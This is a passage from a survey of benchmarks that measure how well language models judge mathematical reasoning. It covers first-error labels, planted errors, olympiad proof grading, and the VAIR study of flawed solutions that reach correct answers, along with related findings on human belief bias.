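The 500 also exclude solutions that were discarded because the annotators disagreed. A flawed solution could stay in the set only if three annotators named the same first error, which is harder than agreeing that there is no error. In the finished Omni-MATH set, the first three annotators had all agreed on 80.1% of the sound solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. The discarded solutions were therefore probably flawed more often than the rest, which would make 51.8% an underestimate. However, the annotators counted missing justifications as errors, so a more lenient reader would accept some of the 259. The labels can't be used to work out how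 many, because the annotators didn't record which kind of error they had found.

Among the first judges tested on ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average F1 of 5.1% across the four sources, GPT-4o 61.9% and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9%. o1-mini reached 82.4% even on the Omni-MATH solutions, so ProcessBench already left little room to distinguish strong judges when it was released in December 2024.

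### What a first-error label leaves out

BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench label a flawed chain with the number of one step, so a slip counts as much as a fatal gap. Suppose one solver of the bike-trip problem writes "60 − 15 = 46" but carries on with the correct 45, while another never works out where the second stop is. Each chain gets a single error label, although a teacher would treat them very differently. A judge that catches only slips can therefore score the same as one that catches only gaps, even though the latter is much more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a proof.

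A judge also gets no credit for finding a later error. If it overlooks a harmless slip in step 2 but finds the mistake that ruins step 6, it scores no better than a judge that accepts the whole chain. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats naming the wrong step as a distinct kind of failure. This is sensible because a wrong location misleads anyone trying to repair the chain but may not matter to someone who only wants to filter out bad chains.

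If a test doesn't score whether the judge locates the error, a judge can reject a flawed proof for a bad reason and still get full credit. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which also grades judges' explanations, found that scoring verdicts alone substantially overstates how well models check proofs.

The score also depends on how the chain is split into steps. With fewer, longer steps, a judge is more likely to pick the right one by chance. Errors in ProcessBench tend to come early, mostly in the first four steps for GSM8K and MATH, so a judge that guesses an early step will beat one that guesses at random.

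### Harder proofs

The solutions in ProcessBench came from models that were well behind the best by 2025. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from olympiad-level competitions, with a focus on those from 2024 onward. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect. Only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Judges that had done well on ProcessBench did much worse here. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score for finding the first error fell from 58.0% to 2.5%, and the best trained step scorer's fell from 78.3% to 37.3%. GPT-5 was the strongest of the 29 judges, with a balanced F1 of 69.7%. It scored 89.5% at deciding whether a whole proof was correct, so it must often have recognized a bad proof without picking the step the annotators had marked.

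Pandit and colleagues compare the scores with 50%, the result of a coin toss. That baseline suits a yes-or-no judgement, but finding the first error by luck is much harder. The proofs average 9.3 steps. A judge that accepts half the proofs at random and picks a random step in the rest would accept 50% of sound proofs and find the first error in about 0.5 / 9.3 = 5.4% of flawed ones, giving a balanced F1 of about 10%. The step scorer's 37.3% is poor but well above chance.

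The judges tended to miss unsupported claims. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an equation held in general but had shown it at only one point. The annotators rejected the step, while Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap. Telling a judge to reason for longer helped. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B improved at labelling every step, from a balanced F1 of 61.5% at its lowest effort setting to 74.6% at its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped, as one would expect if a model keeps missing the same mistakes.

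The best wording of the request varied by judge. Of 23 prompted judges, 12 were better at finding the first error when asked to label every step, and the other 11 were better when asked to name its location directly.

Labelling every step avoids some problems of first-error labels but can count one mistake many times. Pandit and colleagues label everything derived from a mistake as incorrect, so their 780 incorrect steps contain fewer than 780 separate mistakes. A judge that finds one early error and rejects every step that depends on it gets credit for all of those steps, while a judge that checks each inference on its own merits loses credit whenever it accepts a valid inference from an earlier error.

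Hard2Verify has only partly replaced ProcessBench. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) chose it as the hardest public set with step labels, noting that its solutions are much longer than even ProcessBench's olympiad ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* also uses it, and *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* uses both sets. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still used ProcessBench to compare trained step scorers, many of which have plenty of room to improve on it. The 29 judges tested on Hard2Verify date from 2025 or earlier, and models have become far better at mathematics since, so their scores show how hard the set is better than they show how well current judges perform.

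### When the test is in the training data

A judge that saw a problem during training may have memorized its answer, and can then reject a solution because its final answer is wrong, without checking the reasoning. This could happen with ProcessBench, because its problems come from four widely used public sets. In Hard2Verify, 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended questions, most of them requests for proofs, so there is usually no short answer to memorize.

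Using recent problems protects a test from contamination only temporarily. Pandit and colleagues published their proofs and labels in October 2025, and developers may have trained later models on them, deliberately or not. Jacovi and colleagues asked anyone who redistributes REVEAL to observe restrictions meant to keep it out of training data, but these work only if everyone complies. *Reasoning Jury* calls Hard2Verify the most contamination-resistant set of its kind, but that resistance has probably weakened since the set's release.

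### Planting errors in correct chains

Planting errors removes most of the labelling work. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from correct solutions in PRM800K, a large collection of mathematical solutions with human labels on each step. GPT-4o then rewrote them to introduce particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply. The dataset has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels, far more than experts could produce at Hard2Verify's rate of two and a half hours per proof.

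Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases and found the change correct and reasonable in over 92% of them. If the remaining cases are similar, up to about 500 of the 6,216 are flawed. People scored 83.8% on a measure that combines performance on sound and faulty steps, and the best model, Google's Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8%.

PRMBench sorts errors by type, which allows a more detailed diagnosis than a single step number, but some of the types have little to do with validity. About a quarter of the cases test whether a judge notices redundant or circular steps. A redundant step can be valid, and REVEAL's annotators were instructed not to hold irrelevant steps against a chain. A judge loses credit in PRMBench for correctly concluding that a redundant step follows from the previous ones. The overall PRMBench score therefore partly measures style and utility, and researchers who want to know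 whether a judge can recognize valid reasoning should look at the scores for the separate categories.

One category contains only correct alternative solutions, to test whether judges accept unfamiliar methods. MetaMath-13B, an open model, scored 99.5% in this category and between 44% and 51% in each of the other eight. It seems to accept nearly everything, so its 99.5% is not evidence that it can evaluate alternative solutions.

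PRMBench also inherits problems from PRM800K, the source of its correct solutions. These solutions come from both the training and test portions of PRM800K, which developers have used to train step scorers. Such a scorer may have been trained on the original chain and could detect that a sentence has changed. Zheng and colleagues guarded against a similar leak in their own scorer by removing every training problem that also appears in ProcessBench. The human labels in PRM800K may contain mistakes too. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that annotators could qualify by agreeing with reference labels just over 75% of the time. They infer that up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong, but a minimum for admission isn't a measured error rate. Song, Su and colleagues also filtered out low-quality solutions before planting errors.

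### Traces of the editor

When someone makes a real mistake, the rest of the solution usually builds on it, but when an editor who already knows the right answer inserts one, the later steps may not. Chains in PRMBench average 13.4 steps, with the first error at about step 8, but only 2.1 steps are labelled as errors. On average, then, more than five steps follow the first error, and only about one of them is labelled faulty. Either the later steps mostly don't build on the error, or steps that do build on it weren't labelled. In the first case, a judge could find the error by looking for the step that doesn't fit the others.

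*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) documents how models go wrong when asked to write mistakes on purpose. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a word problem and a wrong answer, and asked for the reasoning of a seventh-grader who would arrive at that answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and ends up with 12. The package held 10 spoons, but the required wrong answer was 4. The model set up x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found x = 10, then subtracted 6 without justification and gave 4 as the answer.

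Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". In a related pattern, "incoherent-forced", the chain uses broken arithmetic or invented numbers just to reach the target. A model acting as a teacher graded 26,584 of these chains for realism on a scale from 1 to 5, with instructions to give a 1 to any chain showing either pattern. It gave a 1 to 23.8% and a 5 to 67.3%. The grader could be wrong about individual chains, and only a person familiar with real students could confirm the proportions. Still, the spoon example shows why a judge might do well on planted errors, where it only has to notice an arbitrary jump at the end, and badly on natural ones.

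PRMBench didn't require GPT-4o to reach a particular wrong answer, so forced endings may be less common there. Stronger models aren't necessarily better at writing convincing mistakes, though, because doing so goes against their training. When Ikram and colleagues gave models a flawed chain and told them to continue without correcting it, Claude Opus 4.6 still reached the correct answer 70.4% of the time.

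### Planting errors by hand in olympiad proofs

People can plant errors more carefully. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, along with marking schemes that award up to 7 points. They picked a target grade at random and damaged a solution so that it would earn that grade. A flaw in a fundamental part of the argument lost more points because later parts depend on it. The 48 solutions they made this way form the human-made part of Trojan-Bench.

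Grades from 0 to 7 address the main weakness of first-error labels, because a slip now costs less than a fatal gap. The usual measure of agreement on such a scale is the quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / 49

O_ij is how often one grader gives grade i while the other gives j, and E_ij is how often this would happen if their grades were unrelated. A disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

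Two experts reached 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and grades within one point of each other to 85%. Since experts disagree this often even when the errors were planted according to a marking scheme, a model shouldn't be expected to match either expert perfectly.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models in two settings. In the full setting, the judge receives the reference solution and the marking scheme. In the blind setting, it receives only the problem and the candidate solution. In the main comparison of 14 models, none reached a kappa of 0.70 in the full setting, a level that some education researchers accept for automated scoring. The best kappa in the blind setting was 0.53. When the researchers took the most common of 16 grades, the reference material raised kappa by an average of 0.06, but some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without it. These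 models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up instead.

The full setting has its own weakness, because every candidate solution is an altered copy of the reference solution. A judge that has both can look for differences between them without understanding the proof. Even with this help, models fell short of the experts. The shortcut would fail if a real contestant used an entirely different method, so the models' scores in the full setting may overstate how well they would grade real solutions.

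Ospanov and colleagues produced more cases by having Claude Opus 4.6 plant the errors, criticize the result and revise it. Experts graded 50 of these solutions, and their grades agreed with the intended ones at a kappa of 0.78. The other models graded the machine-made set more accurately than the human-made one, with a kappa 0.07 higher on average. This fits the suspicion that models leave traces when they plant mistakes, but the difference is modest and each set in the comparison contains only 48 solutions.

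Training on these solutions affected two Qwen models differently. On machine-made solutions, the kappa of the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.02 to 0.35 with the reference material (the full setting) but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without it (the blind setting). The model may have learned to compare solutions with the reference, or to apply the marking scheme, which is a more useful skill. It could do neither in the blind setting. The 27-billion-parameter model gained more in the blind setting (from −0.11 to 0.06) than in the full setting (from 0.36 to 0.47). Even after training, neither model's blind grades agreed with the intended ones much better than chance.

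### A grader that argues for every grade

Ospanov and colleagues also tried to get better grades from existing models without retraining them. Their grader, MABGrader, has a model write a defense of every grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair a defended grade is, from 1 to 5, over 16 rounds. To decide which grade to examine next, the program treats the grades as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines. After trying every grade once, it picks the one with the highest value of

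average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t / N)

Here the ratings run from 0 to 1, t is the round, N is the number of times the program has tried that grade, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for grades with few ratings, so the program returns to them occasionally instead of settling too early on one that happened to rate well.

The baseline uses an earlier prompt from a system called ProofGrader. The model grades the solution 16 times, and the most common grade becomes the final grade.

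| Model | Kappa, most common of 16 grades | Kappa, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The headline gain of 26.4% is the average of the four relative improvements. In absolute terms, kappa rose by about 0.10 on average, and the strongest grader didn't improve. Much of the benefit seems to come from correcting scores that were too high. With the earlier method, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview 1.3, and MABGrader reduced these errors to 0.2 and 0.3. But Qwen3.5-27B went from scoring 1.9 points too high to 1.0 too low. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because the test used only 48 solutions to six problems.

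MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because both the defenses and the ratings refer to them. Competition organizers write these anyway, but nobody has them for a new theorem.

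## Judging flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer

A judge that can solve a problem may reject a flawed solution just because its answer is wrong. To rule out this shortcut, Sun and colleagues built VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), a set of 1,001 flawed solutions that all end in the right answer.

### Four ways to spoil a solution

The researchers took math problems with correct solutions from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, added one of four flaws to each copied solution, and checked every result by hand.

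| Flaw | How the researchers introduced it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Delete a fact from the question that the solution still uses | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | Delete an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Have Gemini 3 Flash assert the answer in academic language instead of deriving it | 256 |

One of the solutions with a missing step is for the bike trip. It puts the first stop at 20 miles and computes that 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain. Then it concludes that the stops are 25 miles apart, without using the fact that the second stop came 15 miles before the end. One of the circular solutions is for a problem about 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. It cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks.

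The models graded these solutions from 0 to 3, and a solution counted as accepted only if it scored 3. For comparison, they graded 861 correct solutions and 861 solutions by Gemini 3 Flash with both faulty reasoning and a wrong answer. They also solved the 861 original problems.

### How the models did

Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models at high reasoning effort. Each solved at least 94.7% of the problems, accepted at least 90.5% of the correct solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers, but they did much worse on VAIR.

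| Model | Share of VAIR solutions rejected |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

GPT 6 Astra and the other three models scored between GPT 5 and Claude Fable 5. The difference between solving and judging scores, which Sun and colleagues call the production-evaluation gap, is at least 43 percentage points for GPT 5 but only 11 to 17 for Claude Fable 5. All nine models solve these problems almost perfectly, so solving ability can't explain the large differences between them on VAIR.

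Most models caught the circular solutions. Many missed shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. They missed more flaws in solutions to MATH problems than in solutions to the easier GSM8K problems. When they noticed a flaw, they usually gave the solution a 0 or a 1.

The judges may have scored near-perfectly on wrong answers because they recognized the style of Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote all those solutions. To test this, Sun and colleagues had it write 240 more that imitated the tone, notation and layout of the original correct solutions. Five models rejected between 88.8% and 99.6% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 97.4% to 88.8%, so the earlier wrong solutions may have been somewhat easier to spot. But even 88.8% is higher than any model's score on VAIR.

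Even when the style matches, the two sets differ in the kind of flaw as well as in the final answer, so comparing them can't show how much a right answer affects the judgment. One of the new solutions, for example, gives 18,000 − 3,000 as 12,000. A judge might catch that error but overlook a missing step, whatever the final answer was.

### How people did

Sun and colleagues gave the same tasks to 195 American adults. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, all to different problems. They had the same grading instructions as the models and could use calculators but not AI. They earned $10 plus 10 cents for each correct response.

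People solved 80.8% of the problems. They accepted 83.1% of the correct solutions and rejected 80.3% of the solutions with wrong answers. They rejected 74.5% of the VAIR solutions, 6.3 points below their solving rate. This gap is small, and its size is uncertain because the margin of error is roughly 5 points with 585 responses per task.

A small gap is easier to achieve with a lower solving score. If people had solved 95% of the problems and judged just as well, their gap would have been about 20 points, larger than Claude Fable 5's. The absolute scores are more informative. People rejected more VAIR solutions than most of the models did, but they also wrongly rejected 17% of the correct solutions, compared with less than 10% for every model, so some of their success may come from being strict in general. Balanced F1, which accounts for both rates, is 78.6% for people. The published ranges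 imply a score of at most 67.3% for GPT 5 and at least 86.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Even this comparison favors people, because all the problems they saw came from GSM8K, while just over half of the models' VAIR solutions were to problems from MATH. A fair comparison would use the models' scores on the 240 items that people saw.

People were also close to chance on solutions with missing steps, rejecting about half of them. They rejected only 17% of correct solutions, so some people did notice the gaps. The adults who gave full marks to a solution with a missing step may have overlooked the gap, or they may not have minded it.

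### When people check an argument

Comparing production with evaluation is an idea from psychology. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue that reasoning evolved mainly for argument. People produce arguments to persuade others, and they evaluate other people's arguments to avoid being misled, which is part of "epistemic vigilance". On this theory, people would be expected to be lax about their own arguments and demanding about other people's.

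Mercier and Sperber draw some of their evidence from groups. Only about 10% of people solve the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, on their own, but in one experiment with groups, 80% got it right. In the transcripts, most of the other members changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong, which suggests they weren't just deferring to whoever seemed smartest.

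Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, compared how people treat the same argument when they produce it and when they evaluate it. Participants answered five logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument from "another participant", and could change their own answers. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and attributed a different answer to the participant.

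Among those who didn't notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument in one experiment and 58% in another. They were also fairly discerning. In the first experiment, they rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. In the second, participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could revise the answer. Writing the argument did little good, since they changed 17% of their wrong answers but also 13% of their right ones.

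About half the participants said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them from this analysis. Those who noticed had answered correctly more often than the rest, so Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some of the remaining participants just weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

This research doesn't predict that people will do well on VAIR, because people scrutinize arguments most closely when they disagree with the conclusion, and the conclusions in VAIR are right. Trouche and colleagues note that people who agree with a conclusion are both more likely to accept the argument and worse at telling good arguments from bad.

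Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, showed how strong this effect can be. They asked 24 students whether conclusions followed from short passages. In one passage, no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. It doesn't follow that some addictive things aren't cigarettes, although most people know that's true.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
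|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 92% accepted | 46% accepted |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 92% accepted | 8% accepted |

When the conclusion was believable, the students accepted it just as often whether or not it followed from the premises. Psychologists call this belief bias. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues) discusses two main explanations for why logic matters more when the conclusion is unbelievable. People may check the logic only if they don't believe the conclusion. Or they may apply the wrong standard because they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily.

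Both explanations could also apply to models. A model may stop checking for flaws once it identifies the answer as correct, or it may detect a flaw but not count it against the chain.

It is unclear why people lost only 6 points on VAIR. Many of them may not have known the right answer, in which case seeing it in a solution couldn't have reassured them. They spent less time grading solutions than solving problems, so they may not have worked out the answers themselves. The models, by contrast, wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving problems. The human data can't be used to test this explanation, because nobody graded a solution to a problem they had also solved.

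### Step scorers and a model that writes nothing

Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models, which are built to judge reasoning, and they did no better. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM give each step a probability of being correct, and the researchers rejected a solution if any step fell below 0.5. GenPRM-7B writes an analysis of each paragraph and then gives a verdict.

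Sun and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that generates no text. It takes a description of a situation and returns probabilities for a fixed set of options or for the levels of a grading scale (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*). Sun and colleagues averaged the four possible grades, weighting each by its probability, and rounded the result.

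These four judges accepted 79.3% to 89.8% of correct solutions and rejected 69.5% to 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but they rejected only 41.6% to 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. The smaller Qwen scorer did best on VAIR, rejecting 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step, while the worst of the four rejected only 18% of those with a missing step. Jev's result is less surprising than the others because Deußer and colleagues found that it is weaker at grading against a rubric than at many simpler classification tasks.

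Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons why the step scorers fail. The scorers may give too little weight to earlier steps, so that a correct calculation gets a high score even if no earlier step supplies its numbers. Their training labels may also be misleading, because developers often label a step by whether a model can still reach the right answer from it. Neither explanation has been tested, and the first would apply whether or not the final answer is right.

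### What the judges write

Sun and colleagues propose that the reasoning models have an answer confirmation bias, in which a judge works out the right answer, finds it in the solution and becomes less inclined to fault the reasoning. They looked for evidence of this in what the judges wrote while grading.

Claude Haiku 5.5 classified each judge's written reasoning, or a summary when the developer doesn't release the full text. It recorded whether the judge solved the problem first or went through the solution step by step, and whether the judge missed the flaw, noticed but excused it, or penalized it. The judges solved the problem first on a substantial share of VAIR solutions. They often missed or excused the flaw, but rarely did either when the final answer was wrong.

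DeepSeek R1's evaluation of the bike-trip solution is an example of an excuse. The solution never mentions the 15 miles. R1 identified the omission but called it minor, assumed that the student had "internally used" the 15 miles to compute 40 − 15 = 25, and gave full marks.

Claude's classification isn't very reliable. When the researchers labelled 100 cases by hand, they agreed with Claude on 73% of the labels for how the judge worked and 75% of those for how it handled the flaw. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 62% and 65% of their labels. In one published example, GPT-5.4 graded a solution with shuffled steps. It described the order as scrambled and "not ideal" but gave full marks because it found no real logical flaw. Claude labelled this as missing the flaw completely, even though GPT-5.4 had mentioned the scrambled order.

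The instructions to Claude also contain part of the conclusion, because they define solving the problem first as solving it and then glossing over the student's steps. A judge that solved the problem and then checked every step carefully wouldn't fit either category. The label's frequency is therefore weak evidence that solving first leads judges to skip the checking.

### Looking inside the models

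Sun and colleagues acknowledge that what a judge writes may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so they examined four open-weight models: GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 235 billion parameters. All four had a similar gap between solving and judging.

The researchers trained linear probes on the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, here the probability that a solution is sound. The researchers used the activations at the end of the solution, just before the model starts writing its evaluation.

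Sun and colleagues trained the first probe on correct solutions that the model went on to accept and VAIR solutions that it went on to reject. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified up to about 89% of new solutions of these kinds, but its accuracy fell below 50% on VAIR solutions that the model wrongly accepted. They conclude that the right answer can corrupt the model's representation of flawed reasoning.

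A simpler explanation may be that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, since the model accepted every sound solution in the training examples and rejected every flawed one. If so, the probe would have to fail on flawed solutions that the model accepted, because the verdict is wrong in those cases.

A second probe, also trained on solutions that fooled the model, is a better test. In GPT-oss-20B, it still performed near chance on those solutions, which suggests that the activations contain no easily readable sign of the flaw. However, the results by type of flaw don't fit this interpretation well.

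| Flaw (GPT-oss-20B) | Rejected by the model | Identified as flawed by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |

If both percentages for shuffled steps describe the same solutions, the probe correctly classified at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model wrongly accepted. From this breakdown, Sun and colleagues conclude that the model represents the flaw internally but fails to act on it. This conclusion and the corrupted-representations explanation can't both be right about shuffled steps. The probe may also be detecting something incidental. A shuffled solution often doesn't end with the step that produces the answer, and a probe could detect that even if the model doesn't represent whether the reasoning is sound.

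The researchers also applied probes at ten points during each evaluation. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B accepted, the estimated probability that the reasoning was sound started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. It looks as if its own evaluation gradually led the model to accept the solution, but these probes were trained on the same two groups as the first one, so they may only track the verdict as it forms.

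### Changing the answer

The most direct test keeps the reasoning and changes only the answer. Sun and colleagues took VAIR solutions that had fooled a model and added 1 to the final answer, changing 25 to 26, for example. In the simplest version, the model graded the altered text. In the others, it received the original text, but the researchers replaced its activations at the answer with those from the altered text, a technique called activation patching. They patched either all layers or only the layer where a probe had been most accurate.

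| Model | Answer changed in the text | All layers patched | One layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The percentages are flip rates, the shares of these solutions that the model now rejected. Flip rates for different types of flaw ranged from 40% to 67%, with no statistically significant differences between types.

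So the answer clearly affects the verdict. This experiment avoids the problem with comparing VAIR to Gemini 3 Flash's solutions, since the reasoning is identical. But the altered answer is wrong, and a judge should reject a solution with a wrong answer even if it finds nothing wrong with the steps. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B accepts an empty argument about simplifying an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejects the same argument because a coefficient should be 21 instead of 22, but still doesn't object to the reasoning.

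A judge that tolerates missing steps but has no answer confirmation bias would also accept the original solution and reject the altered one. Showing that the right answer had been hiding the flaw would require counting how often a judge names the planted flaw after the change, which flip rates don't measure.

Sun and colleagues have moderated their claim. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, they wrote that the validity of the answer "is responsible for" the bias. In the revised version, they call it "a causal factor" and say that the right answer and flaws that models tend to overlook together cause failures.

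Missing premises also count against the idea that judges solve the problem and match the answer. A problem with a necessary fact deleted cannot be solved, so a judge that tried to solve it should discover the flaw. But GPT-oss-20B accepted about a third of the solutions supplied for such problems. It may have taken the missing number from the solution or remembered the original problem. Sun and colleagues consider memorization unlikely because ProcessBench came out in December 2024, after or close to the training cutoffs of several of the models, and because the models did about as well on problems from the older sets. The release date doesn't rule out memorization of the problems, though, because only the solutions in ProcessBench were new.

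### Overlooking a flaw or forgiving it

The grading instructions are clearer about some flaws than others. They include examples of a shuffled solution, which gets a 1, and a solution that relies on a missing premise, which gets a 0. A model that gives full marks in these cases is not following its instructions, even if a reasonable teacher might also give full marks. The instructions include no example of missing steps. The scale lists "logical leaps" among the reasons for a 1, but the judge has to decide how large a leap is too large.

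Models did worst on missing steps, the flaw that the instructions defined least, and people found it difficult too. This suggests that some of the judges' apparent errors there are disagreements about how much a student has to write down. In the bike-trip solution, the missing subtraction is easy to supply, and a teacher who cares mainly about whether the student understood might let it pass. Full marks for the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" are much harder to defend. GPT 6 Astra gave them after crediting the student with an equation the student never wrote.

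Experts also disagree about whether an argument is valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether one argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

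Sun and colleagues partly answer this objection. They gave the open-weight models a shorter set of instructions that told them to fail any solution with "logical gaps or leaps", even if the final answer was right. All four models still had the gap, so the wording is a less likely explanation, at least for these models. But the result doesn't establish how much reasoning a solution has to leave out before it should fail. A set of missing steps that several independent graders all considered essential would give a cleaner result, since the researchers checked the solutions themselves and their human participants were split on this type.

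### Harder problems and the role of training

VAIR consists of problems that the models can nearly always solve, which makes the results striking but also limits how far they generalize. A judge that can't solve a problem has no answer of its own to confirm, so this bias should matter less there. Other weaknesses may matter more, as lower scores on problems from MATH suggest.

The judges in Hard2Verify also tended to accept unsupported claims, although most of the problems were open-ended and had no short answer to match. Models could therefore be lenient about gaps whether or not they know the answer. But the statement in a proof problem is usually true, so a judge may have good reason to believe the conclusion there too. VAIR provides no evidence about fields outside mathematics, where people often disagree about both the conclusion and what counts as a good argument.

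Sun and colleagues attribute the bias to training that rewards models for reaching correct answers, whatever the quality of the steps. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they didn't test it. The large improvement from o1 to Claude Fable 5 shows that a model can be excellent at reaching answers and still judge VAIR solutions fairly well. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve judging, but outsiders can't tell what made the difference without knowing how the companies trained these models. A proper test, which they leave to future work, would involve training copies of the same model with different rewards, some for correct answers and some for checking steps, and comparing their scores on VAIR.

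## The same models tested on producing and on judging

Current models solve nearly every problem in VAIR, so it can't show whether better solvers are also better judges. Other researchers have had the same models solve harder problems and judge solutions, and their results seem to conflict. In some studies the two abilities rise together, in others they are barely related, and in one, models learn to judge solutions before they learn to produce them. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured each ability.

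### Early comparisons

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) popularized the idea that models might produce better than they judge. People usually have to understand something before they can produce a good example of it. The paper proposed that generative models may not need to, and its experiments with language and images supported this, though results varied by task.

*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) applied the idea to judging answers. In its main illustration, GPT-4 answers a question correctly and then marks the same answer wrong, though one example can't show which task a model does better. The paper also distinguishes evaluation accuracy, which is how often a model correctly judges other models' answers, from evaluation faithfulness, which is whether its judgments are consistent with its own answers. Faithfulness in this sense is unrelated to whether a chain reflects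 the model's computation. A model that gives a wrong answer and later marks it correct is consistent but inaccurate.

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) had models answer each question several times and then choose among their own answers, and compared the accuracy of the choices with the accuracy of the answers. Choosing at random would, on average, be as accurate as answering. The researchers hypothesized that models are no better at choosing than at answering, and in 54 of 56 experiments a statistical test failed to reject this. These results don't confirm the hypothesis, because such a test can easily miss a small gain. The strongest models, including GPT-4-turbo, did gain a little from choosing on nearly every task.

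### Proving and judging university mathematics

*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, tests models on both writing and judging proofs. Its 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at doctoral level, come from textbooks, course exams, doctoral qualifying exams and a student competition. The researchers had an open-weight model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, repeatedly judge several proofs of each problem. They dropped problems whose proofs it consistently accepted, along with proofs that were trivial to judge. Models would therefore probably do better at both proving and judging on a random sample of such problems and proofs.

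For the judging task, experts labelled 888 proofs that models had written. They separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix, and they kept going after the first mistake, where ProcessBench's annotators stopped. One proof tries to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is a recoverable error but the only one that a first-error label would have marked. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is the minimum because it is the only candidate, without proving that a minimum exists.

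The scoring is cruder than the labels because it counts a proof with only recoverable errors as incorrect. A judge that detects such an error but accepts the proof gets no credit.

| Model | Proving, doctoral | Proving, undergraduate | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs, with credit for the reason | Balanced F1, with credit for the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
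| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 48.9 | 64.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
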